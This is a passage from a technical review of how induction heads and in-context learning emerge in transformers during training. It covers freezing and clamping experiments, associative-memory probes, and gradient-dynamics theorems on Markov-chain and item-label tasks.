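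When Bietti and colleagues trained all four matrices together on every token, the feed-forward matrix learned the global bigrams within the first iterations. The output matrix also improved quickly, but accuracy on trigger outputs rose only later, as the key matrices improved. Late in training, the probe scores for the output and feed-forward matrices fell slightly. This doesn't necessarily mean that the network got worse, because the feed-forward layer also receives the induction head's output and may have learned to use it. In that case, the sums above no longer describe the best solution.

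The probes also help explain how the data affect when in-context learning emerges. Using fewer triggers per sequence, or rare characters as fixed triggers, delayed it, apparently because the output matrix learned more slowly from fewer examples. Random triggers also delayed it, but in this case the key matrices learned slowly, since layer 2 has to store a link for every possible trigger. Networks trained with trigger outputs that followed the global bigrams did worse on unusual outputs, whereas those trained on uniformly random outputs did well on both usual and unusual ones.

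### Three gradient steps

Bietti and colleagues also prove that three gradient steps, one for each matrix, can form the induction head. In their setup, each sequence has one trigger token and ends when that token appears a second time. The network must then predict the token that followed the trigger the first time. All other tokens are uniformly random, and the matrices start at zero.

The first step trains the output matrix. Attention is uniform, so the matrix receives an average over the sequence as input. When the answer is k, this input contains, on average, one more k than it does across all sequences. The extra k has weight 1/T in a sequence of T tokens. By the second lemma, the step stores the link from e_k″ to o_k in the matrix.

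The second step trains the second-layer keys. The output matrix now improves the prediction when the model attends to the position of the right answer. Layer 1 still averages over all tokens so far, so this position contains a trace of the trigger just before it. Compared with the right answer's position, the trace is slightly stronger at the trigger itself, weaker at later positions, where the average covers more tokens, and absent before the trigger. The trace at the right answer is therefore stronger than the sequence average, so the step links the trigger to its own trace.

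The third step trains the first-layer keys. Layer 2 now attends to every position from the trigger onward, since they all contain some trace of the trigger. Predictions improve if that trace is concentrated at the right answer, which always comes immediately after the trigger, so training pushes each position in layer 1 to attend to the one before it.

The result explains how each matrix can provide the training signal for the next. It doesn't prove that ordinary training follows this order, because the proof imposes the order. The proof also assumes infinite data, nearly perpendicular embeddings and a simplified softmax in the last step, and it separates the inputs that the second layer uses as keys from those it uses as queries and values. In the second step, the useful signal is of order 1/T, where T is the sequence length, while the bound on the errors is of order T/N, so the argument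 needs a vocabulary size N much larger than T². The experiments don't meet this condition, since they used 65 characters and sequences of length 256. Bietti and colleagues call the error bound crude and expect that a finer analysis could improve it.

Still, one detail of the theorem matches the experiments. The link from position t to position t − 1 has a strength proportional to the probability that the trigger is at t − 1, divided by t. Later positions should therefore have weaker links, and in the freezing experiments the first-layer keys did learn the first 64 positions much faster than the rest. Wang and Sato trace this weakness to absolute positional vectors, which require a separate link for each position. They prove that with relative positions, a single gradient step links each token to the vector for "one place back", with the same strength throughout the sequence. In their experiments,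 a network with relative positions succeeded on sequences where one with absolute positions failed. But these links depend on the tokens, so a token absent from training has none, while absolute positions would still work for it.

Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, drop the assumption of infinite data, though only for one attention layer. A special vector marks the relevant token in each sequence, as if a previous-token head had already done its work, and the network must learn a fixed label for every token. It trains for three gradient steps on N sequences of length L, with V different tokens. If L is larger than d, their condition for success becomes, up to logarithmic factors,

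N d² ≥ V L^1.5 and N d^1.5 ≥ V^0.5 L²

A smaller d lets the network store more pairs per parameter, but the network then needs more data to learn them. On short sequences, it can reach the best possible capacity with little more data than it takes to see every token once, but on long sequences it has to accept either a lower capacity or a need for more data. Vural and colleagues found a similar trade-off in experiments with longer training.

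### Holding parts of the circuit at their final behaviour

Freezing a matrix at its random initial values tests whether other parts can learn without it. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) instead "clamped" parts of the circuit, making them behave perfectly from the start of training, and observed how the rest learned.

The experiments used the item-label task, in which each sequence has two image-label pairs followed by a query. The images came from a set of 50 and the labels from a set of five. Labels were assigned at random in each sequence, so memorizing them didn't help. The network had two attention layers with eight heads each. Its accuracy first plateaued at 50%, when it gave equal probability to the two labels in the sequence. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

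As in Reddy's reduced model, parts that multiply each other's effects can cause such a plateau. Suppose that three numbers a, b and c must multiply to 1, and that the loss is half the squared error. The gradient moves a at a rate of

bc(1 − abc)

If all three start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. All three grow slowly at first and then speed each other up. If b and c are already 1, the rate is 1 − a, so the error in a shrinks exponentially from the start, without a plateau. Therefore, if a part of the circuit learns smoothly once everything else is in place, it probably has no interacting parts of its own.

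Singh and colleagues applied this test to a network with only one active head in layer 2:

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a sudden drop |
| Attention of one previous-token head | Copying in layer 1, all of layer 2 | Much the same |
| Attention and copying in layer 1 | Matching and copying in layer 2 | Sudden drop, less than half as long |
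| Attention of the induction head | Copying the label | Smooth fall |
| Copying the label | Layer 1 and matching | Short plateau, then a quick drop |
| Layer 1 and copying the label | Matching in layer 2 | Close to a smooth fall |

They conclude that the phase change comes from three interacting parts: layer 1, the matching in layer 2, and the copying of the label to the output. Researchers had often considered copying easy and focused on matching. The three parts correspond closely to the three matrices of Bietti and colleagues, although the tasks and methods differ.

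In the clamped networks, more classes slowed only the matching, and more labels slowed only the copying. Both changes delayed the phase change in the full network, so its loss curve alone can't show which step was slowed.

Clamping gives better evidence about causes than a recall probe, because a probe follows one part during ordinary training, when the other parts are changing too. Singh and colleagues demonstrate the problem by replacing the induction head's attention with perfect attention at each checkpoint of an ordinary run. The loss still dropped suddenly, although the network learns copying smoothly when attention is perfect throughout training. However, when they clamped layer 1, they also made the task a bit easier than in an ordinary network by giving layer 2 the copied and original tokens separately instead of added together.

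### Feed-forward layers learn the generic answer

The simplified network stores global bigrams in the feed-forward matrix and handles sequence-specific links through attention. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, tested this division in a task where the two compete for the same prediction. After a trigger, the next token was the correct output for the sequence half the time and a generic noise token, the same in every sequence, the other half.

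A two-layer transformer with MLPs first learned to predict the noise token, and its second MLP stored the link from trigger to noise within the first training steps. The induction head formed later and attended to the correct outputs after earlier triggers, ignoring the noise tokens there. When Chen and colleagues removed the second MLP from the trained network, the probability of the correct output rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98. This is good evidence that the second MLP stores the noise, since removing it changes the prediction directly.

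They analyze a one-layer model near the start of training and identify noise in the gradients as a key reason for the division. But the division depends on the architecture. In a network without feed-forward layers, the attention value matrix held both kinds of information, with the noise token in a separate one-dimensional part.

Chen and colleagues found something similar in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. After "Madrid is located in", the model gave "the" a probability of 0.50 and "Spain" 0.08. Keeping only the largest components of an MLP weight matrix lowered "the" to 0.03 and raised "Spain" to 0.30. The example is suggestive, but the task is different because "Spain" doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model must have stored the fact in its weights.

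### Many heads, MLPs and trained embeddings

Bietti and colleagues also trained all the parameters of a more realistic network, which had layer normalization and an MLP in place of the linear feed-forward layer. The loss and the recall probes changed during training much as before, so the associative-memory view doesn't depend on frozen embeddings, at least in this task.

Probing becomes harder to apply when there are more heads. With four heads per layer, one head in layer 1 attended to the previous token, but several heads in layer 2 shared the induction behaviour, so a probe of any single matrix would miss part of the memory. Singh and colleagues found the same redundancy in their eight-headed network. Its strongest induction head alone solved the task with 98% accuracy, and so did the other seven together. Three previous-token heads supplied the induction heads, with no fixed pairing.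 Training with a single head in layer 2 also worked, but more slowly, so the extra heads speed up learning even if the final network doesn't need them.

Each head can also store fewer associations because its matrices usually have a lower rank than the full vectors would allow, though capacity falls proportionally less than rank. Giorlandino and colleagues calculate that a matrix with a quarter of the full rank reaches a threshold of n log n = 0.31d², compared with 0.5d² at full rank.

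It is also hard to know which vectors to probe for. Singh and colleagues trained a network with its first layer fixed at the final weights of another network. The new network learned much faster if both had started from the same random weights. All the fixed layers had working previous-token heads, but each wrote its copies in its own directions, which layer 2 had to learn to read. In the frozen network of Bietti and colleagues, these directions are known in advance.

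MLPs are also hard to fit into this view, since they aren't sums of outer products. Bietti and colleagues suggest that an MLP can work as a sharper memory, in which each hidden unit responds only if its input is close enough to a stored vector. This filters out the noise from overlaps and lets the MLP store separate answers for combinations of tokens. Nichani, Lee and Bietti prove that an MLP with m hidden units can store a number of pairs proportional to m × d, up to logarithmic factors, though their embeddings are random rather than learned.

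If the embeddings are trainable, the facts may be stored entirely in them rather than in the weight matrices. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied networks that had to learn several attributes for each of many subjects. The trained embedding of a subject was roughly a sum of vectors for its attributes, and the MLP only selected the requested one. To confirm this, they froze the MLP and gave the subjects new embeddings constructed for a new set of facts. The network answered correctly without retraining, so the MLP can't have been storing the original facts.

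This is an exception to the memory view, but probably a less serious one for induction heads. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* argues that associative memory is enough for unrelated facts, and that structured embeddings seem necessary only when facts depend on one another. *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (2026) likewise finds that associative solutions fit some symmetric kinds of data, and warns that structure in the embeddings can be incidental. The links in an induction head are unrelated to one another, since each token only has to match its own copy. The global bigrams are less clear, because characters that tend to have the same successors could share part of their embeddings.

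## Theorems on gradient descent: how the two layers learn Markov structure

Freezing and clamping experiments show which parts of an induction head can form only after others, but not why gradient descent learns them in that order. To explain the order, several groups have calculated the gradient in models simple enough to have a formula for it. The smallest is the minimal model of Edelman and colleagues, whose February 2024 preprint calculates the first two steps of training.

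### Two gradient steps in the minimal model

The minimal model computes

f(E) = mask(E W (M E)ᵀ) E

E lists the tokens as one-hot vectors, one row per position, and the mask removes later positions. The matrix M represents layer 1 and contains the trainable list v. The entry v_1 is the weight on the token at the same position, v_2 is the weight on the previous token, and so on. Layer 2 uses W to match the current token with the tokens that layer 1 has retrieved. The output is a weighted count of each token, which serves as its logit.

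In the bigram solution, v is (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and W is the identity matrix, so the model counts how often each token has followed the current one. For the sequence A B A B B A B A, it gives B a logit of 3 and A a logit of 0. In the unigram solution, v is (1, 0, …, 0) and every entry of W is 1, so the model counts how often each token appears and gives A and B a logit of 4 each.

The main lemma concerns chains with two states, where A follows A with probability a and B follows B with probability b, both drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. All entries of W and v start at the same small value. The lemma replaces cross-entropy with a margin loss, which penalizes the model unless the correct logit exceeds the other by at least a margin Δ. Edelman and colleagues choose Δ so large that the penalty never reaches zero. The gradient pushes the correct logit up with the same force however good the prediction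 is, which makes it possible to calculate the average gradient over all sequences.

In a long sequence, most of W's gradient comes from positions far apart, whose tokens are related only through how common each token is in that chain. Let π_A and π_B be these long-run frequencies, and P_mA the probability that A follows m. In the first step, the entry of W for current token m and retrieved token l grows in proportion to the average over chains of

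π_m π_l (π_A − π_B)(P_mA − ½)

This average is about 0.045 when m and l are the same token and 0.011 when they differ. The diagonal entries of W therefore grow about four times as fast as the others, and layer 2 starts to favour matching tokens, as an induction head must. This early preference comes from token frequencies, so it can develop before layer 1 has found any predecessors.

Layer 1 learns almost nothing from the same step. While W is uniform, it makes no difference which token layer 1 retrieves, so the gradient of v_j mainly reflects how many pairs of positions are far enough into the sequence to have a token at the corresponding distance. In a sequence of t tokens, the number of such pairs is (t − j + 1)(t − j + 2)/2. With 100 tokens, this is 5,050 for the current token, 4,950 for the previous one and 1,326 for the token 49 places back. The first step thus pushes v towards the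 current token, but only 2% harder than towards the previous one. A v that leans towards the current token, combined with a nearly uniform W, is the unigram solution. Edelman and colleagues suggest that the model passes through this solution when W changes slowly, and believe that a similar mechanism holds back the full transformer, though the lemma doesn't prove this.

At the second step, W has a stronger diagonal, which adds a term to the gradient of v in proportion to that excess. The term compares earlier pairs of tokens with the final pair. For each distance, it takes the positions where the token that far back equals the current token, and measures how much more than half of the time those positions hold the token that actually comes next. For long sequences, the term is 0.102 for the current token, 0.125 for the previous one, and less than 0.125 at every other distance, so the previous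 token now gets the largest weight. (One part of the 0.125 has the wrong sign in the preprint, which would contradict the lemma, but an earlier integral in the preprint gives the right sign.) Layer 1 therefore learns to attend to the previous token only after layer 2 has begun to match tokens, which agrees with the order that Bietti and colleagues found by freezing matrices.

### Why odd distances grow too

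The same calculation explains the odd pattern in which layer 1 temporarily favours tokens one, three or five places back. A two-state transition matrix has two eigenvalues, 1 and λ = a + b − 1. If λ is positive, the chain tends to repeat its last token, and if λ is negative, it tends to switch. When a = b, a token equals the one n places before it with probability

½(1 + λⁿ)

| Places back | Same token, switching chain (λ = −0.6) | Same token, repeating chain (λ = 0.6) |
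|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The token two places back behaves the same way in both chains, so it can't be used to tell whether the chain switches or repeats. The token three places back gives a weaker version of the same information as the previous token. In the second gradient step, the new term for the token n places back is the average of λⁿ⁺¹/4 over all chains. When a is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, positive and negative values of λ are equally likely, so odd powers of λ average to zero. The term is 1/12 for the previous token, 0 for the token two back, 1/20 for three back and 0 for four back. When a and b differ, the gradient also has a part that doesn't depend on λⁿ, but the alternation remains.

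Chains with a = b also have no unigram signal, since both tokens are equally common in the long run. A corollary in the preprint shows that the pull towards the current token disappears for these chains. The first step instead lowers every entry of v slightly, and it lowers the current token's entry the most. This fits the experiments in which networks trained on chains with uninformative unigrams learned without a long plateau.

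Edelman and colleagues also prove that two steps are enough to reach the bigram solution, but only with a curriculum, in which the training data changes between the steps. The first step uses the original chains. The second uses only chains with a = b between ½ − ε and ½ + ε, which are close to fair coin tosses, and applies weight decay strong enough to erase what the first step left in W. On these chains, |λ| is at most 2ε, so its higher powers are tiny. For ε = 0.1, the term for the previous token is about 40 times the term for the token three back, compared with less than twice when a ranges from 0 to 1. The curriculum therefore removes the unwanted terms at odd distances, which would remain after two steps on the original chains.

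The second step also needs a learning rate about t times larger than the first. (The preprint's main text mistakenly states the reverse.) At a constant learning rate, such a large step would correspond to many ordinary steps, which would fit the quick start and long plateau in the experiments. The comparison is loose, though, because the two steps use different data. A proof with two large steps can show which weights move first, but it can't predict the plateau's length because it has no plateau.

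### How a gradient can find each token's parent

Nichani and colleagues prove a stronger result for a model that keeps the softmax in both layers and is trained with cross-entropy loss. Their task generalizes Markov chains. Each position has at most one parent, which is an earlier position. The graph of parents is the same in every sequence, but the transition matrix is new each time. A token with a parent is sampled from the transition matrix given its parent's token, and a token without one is sampled from the matrix's stationary distribution. If every position's parent is the position just before it, the sequence is an ordinary Markov chain. If each even position has the preceding odd position as its parent, the sequence consists of input–output pairs. A network can store the graph in its weights, but it has to estimate the transition matrix from each sequence.

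They first trained complete disentangled transformers and found that only three blocks of the weights became large. Their theorem assumes that the output block is fixed and only the other two, A₁ and A₂, are trained. A₁ contains layer 1's attention scores between positions, and A₂ compares the current token with the tokens that layer 1 has copied. A₁ starts at zero, so every position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. A₂ starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix, so layer 2 already gives slightly higher scores to matching tokens. Gradient descent trains A₁ first and then A₂.

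This starting point closely resembles the result of the first step in the minimal model, where training alone strengthened the diagonal of W. The two analyses complement each other but don't form a single proof, because the earlier one covers only two states and uses linear attention and a different loss.

While A₁ trains, its gradient favours position j over other candidates for the parent of position i according to the quantity

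g_ij = average over chains of Σ [π(s′ | s) / μ(s′)] × Pr(token j is s, token i is s′) − 1

The sum runs over all pairs of tokens s and s′, where π(s′ | s) is the transition probability and μ(s′) is the long-run frequency of s′. The division by μ comes from the logarithm in the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient divides by the model's current prediction. With uniform attention, that prediction is each token's frequency, so g measures what position j adds beyond token frequencies.

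If j is the true parent of i, g_ij equals the χ² mutual information between the two tokens. This measure of dependence compares how often each pair of tokens occurs with how often it would occur if the tokens were independent, and it is zero only when they are independent. For any other position j, Nichani and colleagues prove that g_ij is at most the average of two χ² mutual informations, one between i and its parent and the other between i and j.

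By the data-processing inequality, information can't increase as it passes through an intermediate step. Any dependence between tokens i and j passes through i's parent, so token j can't carry more information about i than the parent does. Under the theorem's assumptions it carries strictly less, so the parent's score grows fastest throughout this stage. By the end, each position with a parent gives it all but a fraction of order 1/T of its attention, where T is the sequence length. Positions without a parent get almost no gradient and continue to attend evenly. Gradient descent thus works much like the classical Chow–Liu algorithm, which reconstructs a tree of dependencies by picking the pairs with the most mutual information.

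For a two-state Markov chain, g for the token n places back is the average of λⁿ⁺¹, the same power of λ as in the minimal model. If a and b are both uniform, g is 1/6 for the previous token, 0 for the token two back and 1/15 for the token three back. It is also 0 for the current token, whereas the minimal model's second step gave 0.102. Dividing by the token frequencies removes most of what made the current token look useful in the minimal model.

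In a Markov chain, the parent is the previous token, so training A₁ produces a previous-token head. A₂ then grows along the identity matrix until its scale is of order log T, and layer 2 attends almost only to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Together the two layers form a statistical induction head. The excess loss falls as a power of T, up to a logarithmic factor. The trained model also works on chains unlike those in training, if none of their transition probabilities is too close to zero.

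The theorem also restricts the training chains. Their transition probabilities must all be above a minimum, they must not be too close to independent draws, and the distribution of chains must stay the same when the tokens are relabelled. Chains with uniformly drawn rows satisfy these conditions only with high probability. The sequence must also be long compared with the number of different tokens, whereas the three-step proof by Bietti and colleagues requires the opposite. Language models seem to fall between these two cases, because they have large vocabularies and long texts.

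The argument fails if positions have several parents. Nichani and colleagues show that trained networks give each parent its own head, but leave open how training makes the heads differ, since heads that start out equal receive equal gradients.

### When the next token depends on several earlier ones

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, take up the case of several parents. (This is a different group from Chen, Bruna and Bietti.) In their chains, the next token depends on n earlier ones at fixed distances, which needn't be consecutive. Their model has three parts:

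- The heads of layer 1 are copiers. Each has a trainable weight for every distance within a window.
- A feed-forward layer is the selector. It has a coefficient c_S for every small set S of heads, and compares two positions by checking whether all the tokens copied by the heads in S agree.
- Layer 2 is the classifier. It multiplies the comparison by a single trainable number a, applies a softmax, and averages the tokens at the positions it attends to.

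With three heads and sets of at most two, the selector has seven coefficients, including one for the empty set. Once each head copies from its own distance, an earlier position's attention score is *a* times the sum of the shares c_S²/Σc² for every set on which it matches. If one set S* has a share of 1 and *a* is large, the model averages the tokens that followed full matches on S*. If there are no matches, it uses token frequencies instead. Chen and colleagues call this a generalised induction head. It ignores partial matches, whereas the circuit of D'Angelo and colleagues gives them some weight.

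Which set wins depends on a modified χ² mutual information. Let Z_S be the tokens at the distances in S, and μ the chain's long-run probabilities. The criterion is

Ĩ(S) = average of {Σ_e [μ(e | Z_S)² / μ(e)] − 1} × μ(Z_S)

where e runs over the possible next tokens. The part in braces measures how much Z_S reveals about the next token. The factor μ(Z_S) is the probability of that combination of tokens, which is smaller for larger sets because longer matches are rarer. When all combinations are equally common and there are d different tokens, the criterion becomes

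Ĩ(S) = I(S) / d^|S|

where I(S) is the ordinary χ² information and |S| the number of tokens in S. Each extra token must therefore multiply the information by more than d to be worth including. Suppose that d = 2, that the previous token alone has an information of 0.3, and that the last two tokens together have 0.5. Dividing by 2 and by 4 gives 0.15 and 0.125, so training selects the previous token alone, even though the chain depends on both.

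Chen and colleagues defend this penalty as a balance between accuracy and the number of available matches. Matching fewer tokens can improve prediction on a short sequence. But the penalty doesn't depend on sequence length, so it is just as strong on long sequences, where the frequencies after full matches are reliable and using all the parents would be best. The penalty exists because layer 2 attends almost uniformly while the selector is learning. The winning set is certain to be the true parent set if there is only one parent, or if the selector may use only sets of exactly the right size. In their simulation with two parents, Chen and colleagues chose the prior so that the criterion selects the parent set.

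Training again proceeds in stages, now by gradient flow on the cross-entropy loss. In stage one, only the selector learns. Apart from a term that is the same for every set, log c_S² grows at a rate proportional to Ĩ(S), so the best set outgrows the others exponentially. In stage two, the heads in S* concentrate on their own distances, with an error that shrinks like a power of time. In stage three, a grows, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. The theorem doesn't cover training all parts together, but Chen and colleagues expect the same stages in that case because the three rates are so different, and they report experiments in which this happens.

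The theorem assumes that each head starts with a preference for a different distance, which Chen and colleagues describe as "slightly breaking the symmetry". But with three heads, their condition requires each one to give nearly 99% of its attention to its own distance before training begins. The first layer therefore contains good copying heads from the start, including a previous-token head, and the theorem explains how the network selects among them rather than how they form. Varre and colleagues point out that this initialization also removes the stagewise learning seen in experiments.

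Attention at the end of training in the theorem is also less sharp than the description suggests. Stage three follows a until it reaches (log L)/8, where L is the number of tokens in the sequence. A full match then has L^(1/8) times the weight of a non-match. This ratio eventually becomes large, but it is only 1.8 for 100 tokens and 5.6 for a million.

### Why simpler solutions have almost no gradient

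None of these proofs includes a plateau. Varre and colleagues study plateaus by constructing weights that implement a simpler solution and calculating the gradient there, rather than following the weights from their starting values. For sequences in which each token depends on the previous n − 1 tokens, they consider all k-gram predictors with k smaller than n, such as the bigram predictor when the best solution uses trigrams.

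The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for any weight is the average, over all chains and sequences, of

Σ (predicted probability − true probability) × (change in the log prediction per unit change in the weight)

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. The first factor is the model's error and the second its sensitivity. The average can be zero even when the errors aren't, if errors in opposite directions meet the same sensitivity.

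Suppose the last token is B, and the true probability of A coming next is 0.9 if the token before B was A and 0.3 if it was B. If both cases are equally common, a bigram predictor gives A a probability of 0.6, which is 0.3 too low in the first case and 0.3 too high in the second. If the sensitivity of the model's prediction to its weights depends only on the chain and the last token, it is the same in both cases, so the errors cancel in the gradient. The model would have to treat the two cases differently to reduce the errors, and no small change in its weights does that.

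The proof mainly has to show that the sensitivity has this form. In the constructed network, the heads that would copy older tokens output zero, and the parts of layer 2 that would read them are also zero. Each has an effect only if the other is nonzero, so neither gets a gradient. Reddy found the same mutual dependence between the classifier and the attention parameters. The softmax's response to a change in a position's score is proportional to the attention that position already gets, so positions with almost no attention contribute almost nothing. This leaves only the full matches, which all have the same recent history.

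The cancellation is exact only in a limit, so Varre and colleagues call these points near-stationary. Let T be the sequence length and c the scale of the weights, where a larger c makes attention sharper. Their bound on the size of the gradient has one term proportional to √c times the average squared error of the k-gram frequencies, and another proportional to T√c e^(−c). Longer sequences reduce the first term, because observed frequencies approach the true probabilities, and sharper attention reduces the second. The bound goes to zero if T and c grow together.

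For the first term, Varre and colleagues state that the error shrinks exponentially with T, but the mean squared error of an observed frequency normally shrinks only as 1/T. With this slower rate, the bound still goes to zero, as 1/√T if c is proportional to T, but it is much less informative for sequences as short as the 32 tokens in their experiment. They acknowledge that the need for long sequences is hard to remove, because nobody knows exactly which predictor a transformer learns at a finite length, even at the end of training.

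Training could plausibly pause at a point where the gradient vanishes, but this doesn't show that training will reach that point or how long it will stay there. The point could be a local minimum, where every small change raises the loss, or a saddle, where some small changes lower it. Varre and colleagues suggest that curvature or noise eventually moves the weights away from the point, but they leave the analysis of this escape to future work.

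### A network that stays at unigrams

Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Markov*, do determine whether such a point is a minimum or a saddle, but for a much simpler task. Their training sequences all come from the same two-state chain, which changes from 0 to 1 with probability p and from 1 to 0 with probability q. A network can store these two numbers in its weights, so it needs no induction head or second attention layer. The best solution uses only the current token.

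Their theorems concern a one-layer transformer with a feed-forward layer. It has a parameter setting where the model gives state 1 its long-run probability, p/(p + q), whatever the input. Like the unigram predictor, the model then doesn't use the order of the states, but it stores the frequency in its bias instead of counting it in the sequence. The gradient at this setting is exactly zero for any sequence length.

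When p + q is greater than 1, whether this point is a local minimum or a saddle depends on weight tying, the common practice of using the same vector to embed a token and to predict it. Near the point, the current token affects its own logit through the dot product of its embedding with the output vector. With tied weights, this product is a square and can't be negative, so a small change can only push the network toward predicting repetition. That raises the loss, because a chain with p + q greater than 1 tends to switch, and the point is therefore a local minimum. With separate vectors, the product can be negative, and the point is a saddle.

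Experiments with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8 agreed with this. After a 0, the tied network predicted a 1 with probability 0.38 instead of 0.5, while the untied network learned the right value. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, where the chain tends to stay in the same state, both succeeded. Makkuva and colleagues also report that networks with two or more layers paused at the unigram loss before reaching the best solution, regardless of tying or the choice of chain. This resembles the plateau in the in-context task, but they have no theorem for it.

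In another experiment, where the next token depended only on the token before the current one, adding depth didn't help. Networks of every depth Makkuva and colleagues tried kept predicting the long-run frequencies unless the researchers restricted attention to a window of recent tokens. For a one-layer network, windows of up to about 50 tokens worked.

Training on a fixed chain can therefore leave a network stuck permanently, whereas in the experiments on in-context Markov chains, two-layer networks always eventually left the unigram solution. The fixed-chain result doesn't directly carry over to the in-context task, because it depends on a single chain with p + q above 1. The in-context task draws a new chain for every sequence, so training mixes chains that tend to switch state with chains that tend to repeat it.

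### What each theorem assumes

None of the theorems follows two softmax layers, trained together from small weights, through a plateau and out of it, although this is the most striking behavior in the experiments. The table lists the choices that make each proof possible and the questions they leave open.

| Result | Starting weights | What trains, and when | Loss | Attention | Left unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
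| Edelman and colleagues, lemma | All equal | Both layers together, for two steps | Margin loss, always on its linear part | Linear | What happens after two steps; more than two states; the length of the plateau |
| Edelman and colleagues, two-step result | Equal within each layer | Both layers together, but with new data and strong weight decay in the second step | The same | Linear | That training on the original chains alone gets there |
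| Nichani and colleagues | Layer 1 at zero; layer 2 slightly favours equal tokens | Layer 1, then layer 2 | Cross-entropy | Softmax in both layers | Where the early preference in layer 2 comes from; joint training; several parents |
| Chen and colleagues | Each head already attends to its own distance; a close to zero | Selector, then heads, then a | Cross-entropy | Softmax in both layers | How the heads come to differ; joint training |
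| Varre and colleagues | None, since the weights are constructed | Nothing | Cross-entropy | Softmax, close to all-or-nothing | Whether training reaches these points, and how it leaves them |
| Makkuva and colleagues | None, since the weights are constructed | Nothing | Cross-entropy | One softmax layer | Anything about in-context learning; why deeper networks escape |

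## Models with a handful of parameters: the order and timing of learning

With only three trainable numbers, one can follow training from zero to a working induction head while all the parts learn at once. Muşat and colleagues do this for the item-label task. Symmetry limits their network to 19 directions, and they calculate how quickly the three that make up the induction head grow.

### Why only 19 directions move

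In this version of the task, N item-label pairs precede the query. Each item has a random positional vector, and its label has the same vector with the two halves swapped. The network can use these vectors to match each label to its item, but because they are new in every sequence, it can't learn to look at a fixed position, such as position 6.

When a block of weights compares the content of one token with the content of another, its average gradient G is a single number times the identity matrix. Rotating or reflecting all items and labels by an orthogonal matrix E leaves the data distribution unchanged, so G can't change. But the same operation turns G into E G Eᵀ, so G = E G Eᵀ for every such E. If E flips the sign of one coordinate, the off-diagonal entries in that row and column change sign, so they must be zero. If E swaps two coordinates, it swaps two diagonal entries, so all the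 diagonal entries must be equal.

For a block that compares content with position, flipping the sign of every positional vector while leaving the content alone gives G = −G, so the block stays at zero. A block that compares two positions has two free numbers, one for the identity and one for the matrix that swaps the halves. Layer 1 therefore has 3 free numbers. Layer 2 has 12, because its queries and keys can each use either the original vectors or layer 1's copies. The output has 4.

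The argument only works if the weights already have this form, since otherwise a rotation could change the attention scores. Zero weights have this form, and every step along the average gradient preserves it. Muşat and colleagues found the same structure in weights trained on noisy batches of 512 sequences.

Only three of the 19 numbers became large:

- α makes each label attend to its item in layer 1.
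- β makes the query attend in layer 2 to positions where layer 1 has copied the same item.
- γ outputs the vector that layer 2 has retrieved.

Reddy's earlier model has the same three parts, called β₁, α and ξ, but Reddy wrote them into the model instead of deriving them. The induction head doesn't need the other 16 numbers and forms slightly sooner without them. The same structure also appeared in a more ordinary two-layer attention-only transformer with learned embeddings, separate query and key matrices, and cross-entropy loss. In each of its three main matrix products, the largest entries lay in a single block, along one diagonal or the line just below it.

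### Growth rates and waiting times

To calculate the timing, Muşat and colleagues let only α, β and γ learn, by gradient flow from zero. They also assume that all items, labels and positional vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, which requires vectors of at least 2N dimensions. The query always repeats the last item, and no position attends to itself. Under these assumptions, layer 1 copies the queried item into only one label's position, which keeps the formulas short:

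u = e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2)

w = e^(βu) / (e^(βu) + 2N − 1)

loss = 1 − 2γw + γ² [w² + (1 − w)² / (2N − 1)]

Here u is the share of attention that the last label gives to its own item, and w is the share that the query gives to the right label. The output is γ times a weighted average of all 2N items and labels. The second term of the loss rewards weight on the right label in that average, and the third penalizes the length of the output vector.

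At the start, attention is uniform and w is 1/(2N). The rate of growth of γ is then

dγ/dt = (1 − γ) / N

γ grows at once because even a plain average of the sequence contains a little of the right label. It reaches 1/2 after a time of about 0.69N and then levels off near 1. But this barely improves the prediction. For 8 pairs, the loss falls from 1 to 0.94.

The rate for β is a product of three effects. Raising w by a small amount lowers the loss by 2γ times that amount. Raising the right label's attention score by a small amount raises w by about 1/(2N) times as much. And raising β raises that score by only u, which is also about 1/(2N), because layer 1 still averages over everything before the label and so copies only a weak trace of the item. Together,

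dβ/dt ≈ γ / (2N²)

α acts on the same score, but only through β. Its rate is β(1 − u) times the rate of β, so it starts at zero and stays below the rate of β until β exceeds 1.

For large N, the parameters therefore reach 1/2 in the order γ, β, α. Muşat and colleagues prove that the times are Θ(N), Θ(N²) and Θ(N²), where Θ(N²) means proportional to N² up to constant factors. (Their proof sketch gives α a rate too small for this result, but the full proof has the right bound.) The order agrees with the one Bietti and colleagues found with probes and frozen matrices.

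Solving the equations numerically for 8 and 16 pairs gives roughly these times, with a learning rate of 1:

| Event | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| γ reaches 1/2 | 5.5 | 11 |
| β reaches 1/2 | 70 | 260 |
| α reaches 1/2 | 120 | 450 |
| Loss falls steeply | 160 | 640 |

Doubling the number of pairs doubles the first time and nearly quadruples the others.

The last row matters because Muşat and colleagues say that in-context learning has emerged once all three parameters exceed 1/2. The induction head does not yet work at that threshold. With 8 pairs, when α reaches 1/2, the right label gets about 7% of the query's attention, compared with 6.25% if attention were uniform, and the loss is still about 0.92. But α and β are by then speeding each other up, and under the same equations the loss falls steeply at about 2.5N² for large N. The quadratic law therefore seems to hold for this fall in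 loss too, although the theorem covers only the earlier crossing of 1/2.

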